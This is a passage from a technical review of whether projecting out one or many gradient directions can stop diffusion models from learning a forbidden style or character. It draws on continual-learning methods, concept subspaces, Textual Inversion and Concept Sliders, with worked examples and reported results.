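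Rescaling accounts for part of the leak. Before rescaling, full projection leaves $(0, 2, 2)$, and progress on the reworded prompt is 1.6, or 47 percent. Restoring the vector to its original length raises that to 69 percent. With rescaling, projecting out the gradient of one description of a character can make the model learn faster from another. For a description with gradient $(0, 1, 0)$, progress increases from 2 to 2.92.

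These numbers are a hypothetical example that the theorem allows, not measurements from a real model. If the reworded gradient were $(0.99, 0.14, 0)$, which has a cosine of 0.99 with the forbidden gradient, full projection would leave only about 13 percent of the original progress on the reworded prompt.

### Projecting out k directions

The obvious remedy is to collect gradients from several descriptions, noise levels and pictures of the concept. Scale each to length one and stack them as the columns of a matrix $G$. A singular value decomposition writes it as

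$$G = U\Sigma V^\top$$

where the columns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ measure how much of the collection lies along each. Keep the top $k$ directions as the columns of $U_k$ and project them out:

$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{main}} - U_k U_k^\top g_{\text{main}}$$

No other $k$ directions leave less of the collection's total squared length behind. The leftover is $\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \sigma_{k+2}^2 + \dots$, and for every gradient $g_i$ in the collection,

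$$|\langle g_{\text{proj}}, g_i\rangle| \le \|g_{\text{main}}\|\,\sigma_{k+1}$$

The bound also holds after rescaling, because the update then has the same length as $g_{\text{main}}$. For one direction to be enough in the sense of this bound, $\sigma_2$ and every later $\sigma_i$ should be close to zero.

For the two prompts in the worked example, the singular values are 1.26 and 0.63, and the top direction is the average of the two gradients. Projecting out only this average and rescaling leaves progress of 0.40 on the reworded prompt, or 12 percent of the original. Projecting out the forbidden gradient alone left 69 percent. Progress on the forbidden prompt becomes −0.40, so its loss rises slightly. One well-chosen direction can therefore limit progress on the reworded prompt much more than the gradient of the first description used. Projecting out both directions reduces progress on both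 prompts to zero.

The bound does not cover descriptions missing from the collection. Suppose a new description has the gradient $v = Ga + e$, where $a$ lists how much of each collected gradient it contains and $e$ is the part outside their span. Its progress can then be as large as $\|g_{\text{main}}\|\,(\sigma_{k+1}\|a\| + \|e\|)$, and the old collection gives no bound on $\|e\|$. In the example, a third description with gradient $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ would start with progress of 3.40. Projecting out the other two gradients and rescaling would leave 3.30, or 97 percent.

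*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) varies how much of each direction it removes. Because singular values are typically uneven, the method gives the top direction a weight of 1, which removes it entirely, and gives weaker directions smaller weights, which remove them partly. This softens the projection more selectively than using a strength of 0.1 everywhere.

### One gradient or many in continual learning

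Researchers in continual learning faced the same choice years earlier. They train a network on a series of tasks and want to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which later training damages what the network learned before. They want to preserve an ability rather than block one, but in both cases an update should not change the network's behavior on a protected set of inputs.

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) saves computation by using a single direction to correct the new gradient. It stores examples from old tasks and computes that direction as the average loss gradient of a random sample of them. It corrects the new gradient only when the update would raise the average loss on old tasks, because there is no reason to block an update that improves them.

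For a forbidden concept, the desirable sign of the overlap is reversed. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz project out the gradient regardless of sign, so when an update would make the model worse at the forbidden prompt, their method cancels that useful effect. Projecting only when the overlap is positive would avoid this.

Orthogonal gradient descent, the method of Farajtabar and colleagues, stores many gradients after each task. Each is the gradient of the network's outputs for an individual example. The main experiments stored 200 per task, and storing more brought diminishing returns. The method makes the stored gradients perpendicular to one another, then removes from every later update the component that lies in their span. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) leaves the perpendicular step out of its formula.

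The old examples are no longer available when training on a new task, so orthogonal gradient descent uses gradients stored from the old weights. The protected subspace stays fixed, so the claim about an unchanged component holds for the whole run, but the stored gradients go out of date as the weights move. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates hurt the method for this reason. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that the method is robust to forgetting when gradients stay constant, and stresses that changes in the gradients matter in practice.

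Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found a way to avoid much of this problem. In a layer with weight matrix $W$, input $x$ and error vector $\delta$, the gradient is $\delta x^\top$, so it always lies in the span of the layer's inputs. Gradient projection memory collects the inputs that each layer receives during an old task, keeps the top directions from a singular value decomposition, and removes them from later gradients. If the change $\Delta W$ is perpendicular to an old input $x$, then

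$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx$$

The layer's output stays exactly the same, however large the step. If this holds in every layer, the whole network's output doesn't change either. In practice, the method keeps only enough directions to cover a set share of the inputs' squared length, such as 95 or 99 percent, so some interference remains.

Both groups compared their methods with A-GEM on image classification. Farajtabar and colleagues used variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured how well the network still did its first task after learning five. Saha and colleagues averaged performance over all tasks at the end of training.

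| Test | A-GEM | Orthogonal gradient descent | Gradient projection memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels, first of 5 tasks | 85.5% | 79.5% | – |
| Rotated digits, first of 5 tasks | 72.6% | 75.6% | – |
| Different digits per task, first of 5 tasks | 92.9% | 98.6% | – |
| Shuffled pixels, average of 10 tasks | 83.6% | 82.6% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, average of 10 tasks | 64.0% | – | 72.5% |
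| Five unrelated datasets, average | 84.0% | – | 91.2% |

Using more directions did not always work better in these studies. One averaged gradient beat orthogonal gradient descent on shuffled pixels in both studies and lost to it on the other two digit tests. Gradient projection memory beat A-GEM everywhere that Saha and colleagues compared them, but the two methods differ in what they store as well as how much. These tests also used small classifiers, which are very different from a text-to-image model.

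Protecting many directions takes more memory and leaves fewer directions for learning. Storing $N$ gradients takes $N$ times the memory of one. In the largest run by Kothandaraman and Pytlarz, with 108.8 million trainable parameters, a single gradient at four bytes per number would take 435 megabytes, and 200 would take 87 gigabytes. Gradient projection memory needed about 400 times less memory than orthogonal gradient descent on shuffled pixels, but it can run out of directions for learning. After the five unrelated datasets, 78 percent of the gradient space was closed to new updates.

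That last drawback would be serious for selective learning, because the forbidden and permitted parts of a lesson come from the same picture. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) shows that forgetting under ordinary training is worst when the gradient subspaces of old and new tasks align. Its bound multiplies this alignment by the largest squared singular value of the old task's gradients and by how much the network still has to learn. By the same reasoning, a panda prompt and a *Kung Fu Panda* prompt for one picture are a hard pair, because the overlap that makes protection necessary also makes projection remove much of the permitted lesson. The paper's own method keeps only the top principal components of the stored gradients, which helps when tasks share structure.

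### Concepts as subspaces of the score

The discussion so far takes a collection of gradients as given. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, instead derive from probability theory when a concept should occupy a subspace, and how large it should be. They work with the *score* of a prompt $x$ at an image $y$:

$$s[x](y) = \nabla_y \log p(y \mid x)$$

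The score is the direction in which to change the image to make it more probable given the prompt. A diffusion model's noise prediction is the score of the noisy image up to a factor that depends on the noise level, so computing the score requires no further training.

Their central assumption is *causal separability*. For style and content, it requires that one part of the image depends only on the style, another only on the content, and that an invertible function combines them with whatever is unrelated to either. The probability of the image is then a product, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the score:

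$$s(y) = s_{\text{style}}(y) + s_{\text{content}}(y) + s_0(y)$$

Changing only the style changes only the first term. The span of all such changes at $y$ is the style subspace at $y$. To repaint a portrait, Wang and colleagues replace, at every step of generation, the portrait's component in that subspace with the component from a prompt with the new style.

If the concept can take $L$ values, the subspace at $y$ has at most $L - 1$ dimensions, because the score of any mixture of values is a weighted average of the $L$ individual scores, and the differences between $L$ vectors span at most $L - 1$ dimensions. A concept with two values therefore needs one direction. If style consists of independent attributes with $L_1, L_2, \dots$ values, the limits add up to $\sum_k (L_k - 1)$. For example, three attributes with four values each would make 64 styles, but their subspace would have at most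 9 dimensions rather than 63.

To find the style subspace in Stable Diffusion, Wang and colleagues used prompts for a portrait of a mathematician in 28 styles, such as Art Deco and Dutch Golden Age, and kept the leading singular vectors of the differences between the noise predictions. They then tested 49 unlikely combinations of style and content, such as a nuclear power plant in Baroque style. Ten people ranked the results for faithfulness to both style and content. They preferred concept algebra 48 percent of the time and direct prompting 16 percent of the time. The raters judged every method bad in 20 percent of cases.

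The method assumes that a direction computed from one subject will work on another, and it failed when this was not true. Wang and colleagues computed a direction for sex from the prompts "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", then tried to use it to make a portrait of a nurse male. This failed because antlers distinguish male deer but not male humans. An artist's style may pose the same problem, since a painter can treat skies and faces quite differently. A recognizable character seems even harder to capture, because costume, body and face are as much content as style.

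The result for two values supports the one-direction assumption only at each noisy image separately. If the two values are "Van Gogh" and "not Van Gogh" and separability holds, one direction is enough at a given noisy image, but that direction can change from one image to another. Near a picture resembling *The Potato Eaters* it may point toward dark browns, and near a starry sky toward swirls, so a style can have many directions across all noisy images. Prompts that distinguish early from late Van Gogh would also add values to the concept, and so add dimensions at each noisy image.

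The score is a vector in image space, but Kothandaraman and Pytlarz project in weight space. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and $r$ is the error in image space (true noise minus predicted noise), then the gradient of the squared error with respect to the weights is $-2J^\top r$. Both $J$ and $r$ change with the picture, the noise level and the prompt, so even a concept with a single direction at each point of image space can produce weight gradients that spread over many dimensions.

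## Measuring the gradients of one concept

Skierś and colleagues collected thousands of gradients for each of several ordinary words, such as "cat" and "person", and found that each word's gradients spread across dozens of directions. But these are embedding gradients, and they describe how one cat differs from another. No published study seems to have made the same measurement for the parameter gradients of one style, character or person, although the method of Kothandaraman and Pytlarz depends on how widely those gradients spread.

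### From pairs of images to directions

The prompt "A picture of a cat" produces a different cat for each noise sample. ELROND, a method by Skierś and colleagues, turns the differences between these cats into directions in prompt-embedding space.

To get one gradient, take two of the generated images, A and B. Add noise to A up to noise level $t$, and let the network estimate the clean image from the result, given the prompt embedding $c$. Call this estimate $f_t(c, z_t^A)$. The loss is its squared distance from B:

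$$L = \big\|f_t(c, z_t^A) - z_0^B\big\|^2$$

Backpropagation then gives the gradient for the embedding of the word "cat", while the weights and the rest of the prompt stay fixed:

$$g = 2J^\top\big(f_t(c, z_t^A) - z_0^B\big)$$

$J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the estimate with respect to the word's embedding. A small step against $g$ makes the estimate for A look more like B. Multiplying by $J^\top$ discards any difference between the two images that the embedding cannot influence.

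For each concept, Skierś and colleagues generated 10,000 images and computed 10,000 gradients. In SDXL, the text-to-image model they mainly used, each gradient has 2,048 entries. They analyzed the gradients with two methods. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the gradients' variance each explains. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express each gradient as a sum of a few features, here 32, from a long learned list. These features need not be perpendicular.

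### A test with known answers

Nobody knows how many directions "cat" has, so Skierś and colleagues first tried the method on their dataset of colored shapes, where the true number is known. They trained a small diffusion model on 100,000 of these images, with an embedding of 64 numbers in place of a prompt. For each shape, they collected 10,000 gradients at each of 20 noise levels and used a separate network to estimate how many dimensions the gradients filled.

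They then compared the leading principal components with the true subspace. Recall is the share of the true subspace that the method found, and precision is the share of the found subspace that lies in the true subspace.

| Shape | True dimension | Estimated dimension | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

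The circle's low precision comes entirely from the two surplus directions, since eight directions can have a precision of at most 0.75 when only six are true. Those two are real features of the trained model. Shifting the embedding along them changed the image six to nine times as much as shifting it along random directions outside the found subspace. The training data used only nine of the 64 embedding dimensions, and nothing constrained how the model responded to the others. A concept can therefore take up more directions inside a model than the training data suggests.

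Individual gradients were much less informative than the whole collection. In 100 trials with pairs of circles, the researchers checked whether a gradient pointed toward the attributes of the target circle. Even after averaging over 200 noise levels, the correlation was 0.74 for horizontal position, 0.68 for size and only 0.37 for the amount of green. Since a single gradient is this imprecise for plain shapes, it is unlikely to be precise for a cartoon character.

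### Dozens of directions for a cat

Skierś and colleagues shifted a word's embedding in SDXL along either a direction they had found or a random direction of the same length. They measured how much the image changed using DreamSim, a measure of how different two images look, on 2,000 image pairs per concept. They also counted the directions for each concept in SDXL-DMD, a faster model distilled from SDXL.

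| Concept | Image change, found directions | Image change, random directions | Principal components kept | Autoencoder features in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.230 | 0.068 | 77 | 1,635 |
| Dog | 0.223 | 0.073 | 65 | 1,601 |
| Car | 0.249 | 0.085 | 95 | 1,880 |
| Person | 0.261 | 0.091 | 68 | 1,854 |
| Monster | 0.288 | 0.095 | 74 | 1,425 |

The found directions changed the image about three times as much as random ones, which is good evidence that the gradients point in directions the model is sensitive to. It is weaker evidence that everything outside the found subspace has no effect on the image. A random vector in 2,048 dimensions has about a fifth of its length inside a 77-dimensional subspace, so it should change the image a little even if only the subspace matters. The researchers had avoided this problem in the shapes experiment by choosing random directions perpendicular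 to the subspace.

The counts of 65 to 95 depend on a cutoff, and a stricter one would give smaller counts. Skierś and colleagues kept a component if it explained more than about 0.12 percent of the variance, which is 2.5 times the average. Together, the kept components must explain at least 8 to 12 percent of the variance, and presumably explain more. Some of the directions had no visible effect or produced only odd textures.

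The autoencoder's feature counts do not measure dimensions, because its features can overlap. In a separate test, the autoencoder for "monster" used 1,497 features when 2,048 were available and 9,228 when 65,536 were available. The second count is more than four times the number of dimensions in the space.

Still, these results are hard to explain with one direction, or even with five. Two versions of the subspace, computed from separate sets of 5,000 images, overlapped by 93 percent, so most of it does not depend on which images were sampled. The directions also correspond to real variety. By one measure, the dogs SDXL-DMD generates cover only about 21 percent of the reference range. Adding random mixtures of three principal components to the embedding raised coverage to 72 percent, although a measure of fidelity fell from 0.14 to 0.08.

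Most of the variety was in the concept itself. Qwen2-VL, a model that can compare images, identified the intended attribute as the main difference in 97 percent of 300 pairs, compared with 94 percent for SliderSpace, a method that finds its directions with CLIP. However, in a prompt with two subjects, applying a direction strongly to one word could also change the other subject.

All the SDXL gradients come from the highest noise level, because collecting them at every level would have taken too much computation. Skierś and colleagues defend this choice with a small experiment on 500 image pairs, using five noise levels between step 36 and step 50, where 50 is the noisiest. At each level they moved the embedding along the gradient and measured how close the new image came to its target. CLIP similarity rose only from 0.781 at step 36 to 0.791 at step 50. The gradients were also longest at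 the highest noise levels, where the model relies most on the prompt.

The experiment did not compare the directions themselves across noise levels, and it left out the less noisy steps, where fine detail forms. If those steps add new directions, which seems likely for something like brushwork, then 77 is too low a count for a cat over the whole process.

### Variation within a concept and the concept itself

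These counts don't rule out a single direction that makes a cat appear. Both images in every pair show a cat, so whatever all cats share mostly cancels out when we subtract one from the other. Suppose we describe an image with three numbers, for how cat-like it is, its fur color and its pose. Two cats might be $(10, 2, 1)$ and $(10, 5, 3)$, which differ by $(0, 3, 2)$. Ten thousand such differences would reveal the two directions for fur color and pose, but not the one that separates cats from everything else.

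A developer who wants to block a concept cares most about that missing direction, but the others also matter if a model can learn the concept in pieces. But none of the five words is a style, a character or a named person. A cartoon character always has much the same face and costume, so it may well vary along far fewer directions than "cat" or "person".

The other difficulty is that training changes weights rather than embeddings. The embedding gradients of one word span at most 2,048 dimensions, while parameter gradients have millions of entries, and 77 directions in the embedding could correspond to more or fewer in the weights.

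### Low-rank derivatives of the noisy image

Other researchers have varied the noisy image itself and measured how the network's estimate of the clean image changes. The derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian, whose rank is the number of independent changes to the noisy image that affect the estimate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues computed this rank for four models, including the text-to-image model DeepFloyd IF, in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2026, first released in 2024). They counted singular values, from the largest down, until the squares of those counted made up 98 percent of the sum of all the squares.

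The rank was below a tenth of its maximum at noise levels between about 0.2 and 0.7, where 0 is a clean image and 1 is pure noise, and it was close to the maximum at both ends of the scale. For an image with 12,288 numbers, a tenth of the maximum is more than 1,200, so "low-rank" can still mean many directions.

The related paper *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower ranks at the noise level where the rank was lowest. Out of a possible 3,072 for each dataset, the average rank was 10.8 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), 11.5 and 15.8 for two collections of human faces, and 16.7 for animal faces.

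Both groups explain the pattern with a simplified model in which images lie in several mutually perpendicular, low-dimensional subspaces. In this model, the rank cannot exceed the combined dimension of the subspaces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real images often lie on curved or overlapping shapes.

A rank of 16 also applies only near one noisy image. Like the style subspaces of concept algebra, the directions can change from image to image, so the derivatives at thousands of faces could span many more than 16 dimensions.

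The leading directions have recognizable effects. In experiments with portraits from art collections, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that moving a noisy image along the five leading singular vectors changed gender, hairstyle and color, while moving it in a random direction changed almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues built an editing method, LOCO Edit, on this. To change only the eyes in a portrait, it computes the derivatives for the eye region, picks a leading singular vector, and then projects out the five leading directions for the rest of the picture. Human evaluators judged 80 percent of its local edits successful, against 55 percent for the next best method. Without the projection, the edits were less well confined to the chosen region. The original direction was therefore enough to change the eyes, but it also affected the rest of the picture, and reducing that effect required several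 other directions.

### From one image, prompt or noise level to another

A direction is much more useful if it works on images other than the one that produced it. Chen and colleagues applied directions from one image to others, and evaluators judged 91 percent of these transfers successful, compared with 66 percent for the next best method. The directions usually still worked despite differences in sex, face shape and dataset, and despite moderate shifts in position. They also transferred between noise levels, but had almost no effect on an image without the relevant feature.

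This success is partly due to the datasets, most of which place their subject in the center. The direction for changing eyes is a pattern shaped like eyes, and it works on another portrait because the eyes are in roughly the same place. A style covers the whole canvas and a character can stand anywhere, so I expect a fixed pattern to transfer less well for styles and characters.

The wording of the prompt matters as well. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) took 50 captions of everyday photographs and found, for each one, the local directions in which a noisy image could change most meaningfully. Similar captions had more similar sets of directions. The sets for different captions also grew more similar in the later, less noisy steps, where the text has less influence. By analogy, close paraphrases of a character's description probably share much of their gradient,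 while a description in quite different terms may share little with them. Chen and colleagues list the relationship between subspaces under different prompts as an open problem.

Direct measurements of how parameter gradients vary with noise level exist only for training in general, not for a single concept. *Addressing Negative Transfer in Diffusion Models* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trained two models on photographs of faces and computed the cosine between the gradients at every pair of noise levels, averaged over training. Neighboring levels had similar gradients, and the similarity fell smoothly as the levels moved apart. The differences were large enough to reduce image quality. In three of five ranges of noise levels, a specialist model trained only on that range produced better images than the model trained on all levels.

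*Decouple-Then-Merge* (Ma, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where gradients at distant noise levels had low similarity. The paper also plotted the loss around a fully trained model. The loss over all noise levels together was flat at that point, but the loss within a single range still sloped, so the slopes in different ranges must largely cancel. If the gradients for a forbidden prompt also largely cancel, averaging them over all noise levels could hide directions in which the model can still learn the concept at some levels. For example, gradients of $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, 1)$ average to $(0, 1)$, and projecting out that average leaves the larger component of each.

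### Parameter gradients for a single concept

Two studies come close to measuring the parameter gradients of one concept. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, compute such a gradient in order to find the training images that taught a model a concept such as Pikachu. They avoid the ordinary training loss, whose gradients are so noisy that they need extensive averaging. Instead they compare the network's predictions for two prompts, such as "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". If $d$ is the difference between the predictions and $J_\theta$ the matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights, the concept's gradient is a multiple of

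$$J_\theta^\top d$$

The subtraction largely removes from $d$ what the two prompts share, including the pencil style. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz compute their forbidden gradient without such a subtraction, so it also contains the background.

Park and colleagues match this gradient against the gradients of individual training images, and retrieve the right images much more reliably than earlier methods. One vector therefore holds enough information about a concept to identify the training images it came from. But the vector depends on the generated image used to compute it. When they computed the gradient for "dog" from an image of a bulldog-like dog, the method retrieved bulldogs, whereas a gradient averaged over many generated dogs represents dogs in general. They do not report how well the gradients for one concept agree with one another.

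Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep Weighting*, do measure agreement, but for rewards instead of captions. They fine-tuned a small image model to score well on one goal at a time, such as producing automobiles with red in a certain part of the picture. For each range of noise levels they computed parameter gradients on separate batches of images and scaled them to length one. The average cosine between ranges $b$ and $c$ is then

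$$C_{bc} = \mathbb{E}[u_b]^\top\,\mathbb{E}[u_c]$$

where $u_b$ and $u_c$ are the scaled gradients. Using separate batches matters because two gradients from the same pictures can agree merely because they share those pictures. The gradients of Kothandaraman and Pytlarz do share them.

The gradients agreed across only a few ranges of noise when the goal was close to what the model could already draw. They agreed across more ranges when a model had to learn something new, such as how to make a robot walk from scratch. Drawing a handwritten seven, which was absent from the image model's original training data, fell in between. If text-to-image models behave the same way, the gradients for an unfamiliar character may agree more broadly than those for a familiar style, which would help a method that relies on one direction. However, these results come from tiny images and robots, so they are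 weak evidence about text-to-image models.

The missing measurement is the average cosine $C$ between independent pairs of parameter gradients for one character. The gradients would come from many different pictures, descriptions and noise levels, each scaled to length one. Projecting out their mean direction removes, on average, at least a share $C$ of each gradient's squared length. Projecting out a single gradient drawn at random from the collection removes at least $C^2$ on average. With $C = 0.9$ these lower bounds are 90 and 81 percent, so one direction would capture most of a typical gradient's squared length. With $C = 0.3$ they are 30 and 9 percent, and a singular value decomposition would be needed to show whether a handful of directions could remove more.

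A random projection can make the gradients small enough to store while roughly preserving the cosines between them. Attribution methods such as the one Park and colleagues built on routinely compress gradients this way. The measurement would also need control gradients, computed on the same pictures with an unrelated caption, to separate similarity due to the character from similarity due to denoising in general.

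## Adding or adjusting an attribute with one vector

Researchers can search directly for a vector that produces a concept by changing the vector's numbers until the model draws that concept. This doesn't require measuring the concept's gradients. Such searches have often succeeded since 2022, and they are the best evidence for treating an attribute as a single direction.

### One learned word

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced Textual Inversion, which adds a new word to a model's vocabulary from three to five pictures. A text encoder starts by looking up a fixed vector for each word in the prompt, and only then combines these vectors into the prompt embedding. Textual Inversion adds a placeholder word, $S_*$, to the lookup table and searches for the vector that makes the model best at denoising the pictures:

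$$v_* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y, v))\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ is a neutral sentence such as "A photo of $S_*$", or "A painting in the style of $S_*$" if the pictures share a style. The loss is the model's ordinary training loss, but the model's weights stay fixed and only $v$ changes. After about two hours of optimization, a user can put the new word into any prompt. *Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation* (2025) still describes the technique as widely used.

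Gal and colleagues generated 64 images of each concept and compared them with the training pictures using CLIP. By this measure, the generated images were about as close to the training pictures as those pictures were to one another. Using two or three learned words instead of one gave about the same likeness but made the concept harder to place in new scenes.

These results are weaker for shapes and faces than for general appearance. CLIP is not very sensitive to shape, and Gal and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles with precise shapes. They also thought it preserved identity too poorly to raise concerns about forged pictures of private individuals. They did see a risk that people would use it to copy artists' styles. However, their evidence for styles is a set of example pictures, and they usually chose the best of 16 candidates.

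Gal and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe each object well enough for an artist to recreate it, in up to 12 or up to 30 words. Images made from these descriptions resembled the object less than images made with the learned vector. This result is directly relevant to the method of Kothandaraman and Pytlarz, which computes its forbidden direction from a written description. Even if one vector can capture what makes a character recognizable, a description may produce a different vector.

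A learned word is also a point rather than a direction. It replaces a word's vector, and halving it would not necessarily halve the style. The ability to draw the object lies in the model's 1.4 billion parameters, which Textual Inversion does not change. The vector works more like a catalogue number for the object, so it can be short even if the object is complicated.

### Rank-one edits

Personalization methods can also store a new concept in the weights. The smallest change to a layer's weight matrix $W$ is a rank-one edit, which adds the product of two vectors:

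$$(W + b\,a^\top)\,x = Wx + \langle a, x\rangle\, b$$

The vector $a$ determines which inputs trigger the edit, and $b$ is what the edit adds to the layer's output. Perfusion (Tewel et al., 2023) makes edits of this kind in the cross-attention layers, where "keys" determine where in the image a word applies and "values" determine what appears there. Perfusion gives a new concept, such as a particular teapot, the keys of an ordinary, manually chosen word, so that the teapot is placed in the scene as any teapot would be. The values carry its particular look. *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization* (Alaluf, Richardson et al., 2023) uses keys and values in a similar way.

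As with rank-one LoRA, each layer gets its own edit, so the complete change is one direction only when all the layers are taken together.

### Sliders

Textual Inversion and Perfusion capture particular things. For attributes that vary by degree, researchers looked for a vector they could scale to strengthen or weaken the attribute.

Some of the earliest directions for editing an attribute were in the U-Net bottleneck, where adding a single vector could produce a smile. Asyrp, a well-known bottleneck method, trains a function to compute the shift for each noise level, so its direction can vary. Baumann and colleagues say Asyrp gives smooth control, but over the whole image instead of one chosen subject.

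Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, put the direction in the weights. They train a LoRA adapter on a contrast between two prompts, such as "old person" ($c_+$) and "young person" ($c_-$). Given a neutral prompt $c$, the model with the adapter learns to predict

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) + \eta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_+, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_-, t)\big)$$

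where every term comes from the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength of the contrast. After training, the weights become $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$, and the user chooses $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the person older, and a negative one makes the person younger. Whatever the rank of the adapter, this is a single direction in weight space, because the same $\alpha$ multiplies the changes in all the layers.

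The researchers compared the sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits an image by changing the prompt and reusing the attention patterns of the original. They used CLIP to measure how far each edit moved the image toward the description of the attribute, and LPIPS, a perceptual distance, to measure how much the image changed overall.

| Attribute | Prompt-to-Prompt: shift toward attribute | Prompt-to-Prompt: overall change | Slider: shift toward attribute | Slider: overall change |
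|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 | 0.15 | 5.59 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 | 0.15 | 1.56 | 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 | 0.25 | 7.60 | 0.09 |

The sliders produced a larger or nearly equal shift while changing less of the image. This precision comes partly from timing, because Gandikota and colleagues switch the adapter on only after the first few steps, when the layout is already set. The direction is therefore enough to age a face, but the small overall change does not show that it affects only age at every noise level.

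A direction from a single pair of prompts sometimes changed other attributes too. To reduce this in an age slider, the researchers summed the same contrast over prompts that named different races. The vector therefore depends on which side effects someone thought to guard against.

Sliders can also learn from pairs of pictures. One trained on small and large eyes increased eye area by 175 percent, close to the 184 percent in the training pairs. Textual Inversion increased it by 81 percent and changed the rest of the picture much more. Gandikota and colleagues explain that Textual Inversion memorized the people in the training pictures instead of learning the contrast between the pictures in each pair.

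Later work has extended the idea. *Text Slider* (2025) applies continuous control to video as well as images. Prompt Sliders, which *FreeSliders* (2025) uses as a baseline, leave the model unchanged and scale one learned embedding per concept. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains one small adapter whose sign determines whether the lights in a scene are on or off. One direction is most likely to be enough for attributes such as age and lighting, which have two opposite ends, whereas a character has no obvious opposite.

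### Backpropagating the difference between two prompts

Baumann and colleagues learn similar directions in the prompt embedding, which let them change one person in a picture without changing another. Their simplest method, described earlier, subtracts one text embedding from another. Their better method uses the image model to find the direction.

It starts by generating an image from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a person", and stopping at a random noise level. From that noisy image, the model makes three estimates of the finished picture: $\hat{x}$ with the neutral prompt, $\hat{x}_+$ with "old" added and $\hat{x}_-$ with "young" added. Their difference, $d = \hat{x}_+ - \hat{x}_-$, is what aging looks like in this particular image. The method then trains a vector $\Delta e$ so that adding $\alpha\,\Delta e$ to the embedding of "person" changes the estimate by $\alpha d$:

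$$L(\Delta e) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\hat{x} + \alpha\, d - \hat{x}(e + \alpha\,\Delta e)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is random, between −5 and 5, and the full loss also weights the noise levels.

The first gradient is easy to work out. At $\Delta e = 0$ the model's estimate is just $\hat{x}$, so the error is $\alpha d$, and the gradient for one image and one value of $\alpha$ is

$$-2\,\alpha^2\, J^\top d$$

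where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the estimate with respect to the embedding of "person". Because $\alpha$ is squared, examples that make someone older and examples that make someone younger push $\Delta e$ the same way. Like the concept gradient of Park and colleagues, this one is built from a difference between two prompts.

Most of the directions were close to their final form after five updates, each based on ten generated images. So for attributes like age, averaging gradients over a few dozen images seems enough to find a usable direction. This is encouraging for gradient methods in general, but much less so for Kothandaraman and Pytlarz's method, which takes one gradient from one image.

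The learned directions also had fewer side effects than those found by simple subtraction. The subtracted direction for a vehicle's price sometimes turned the car to face the other way, which the learned direction largely avoided. In numerical tests on human attributes, both kinds increased an attribute about equally well, but the subtracted directions changed much more of the image when decreasing an attribute by the same amount.

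Baumann and colleagues trained the directions on only three nouns, "man", "woman" and "person". They then applied them to "child", "mother" and "father", to jobs such as "doctor", "barista" and "firefighter", and to the names "John" and "Jane". The example images show the expected changes in every group, though the researchers did not score the results. Directions learned on SDXL also worked, without retraining, in other models that use one of the same text encoders, including a non-diffusion model. The directions therefore seem to depend more on the text encoder than on the image network.

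A vector learned from a single photograph also transferred to another person. It captured one woman's lips, eyebrows, makeup and hair, and it changed those features in a similar way on a man without making him look like a woman. However, all these subjects are people. A direction for the sex of a deer failed when Wang, Gui and colleagues applied it to a nurse, so good transfer among people is weak evidence of transfer between very different subjects.

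Even the learned directions change more than the intended attribute. Making a woman on a sofa older also changed the sofa and the plants behind her, because the model has learned which rooms go with which people. Leaving the direction out for the first 10 of 50 steps reduced these unintended changes. Two directions can be added together, but their effects interact. A woman with increased age and more makeup had far fewer wrinkles than one with the same increase in age and less makeup.

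### Separate vectors for layers and noise levels

Textual Inversion learns one word vector and uses it in every layer at every noise level. *P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023) gave each of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 its own 768-number vector. In a user study, participants preferred the 16-vector version 76 percent of the time for likeness to the subject and 73 percent of the time for match to the prompt. Training it took 500 optimization steps, compared with 5,000 for the single vector.

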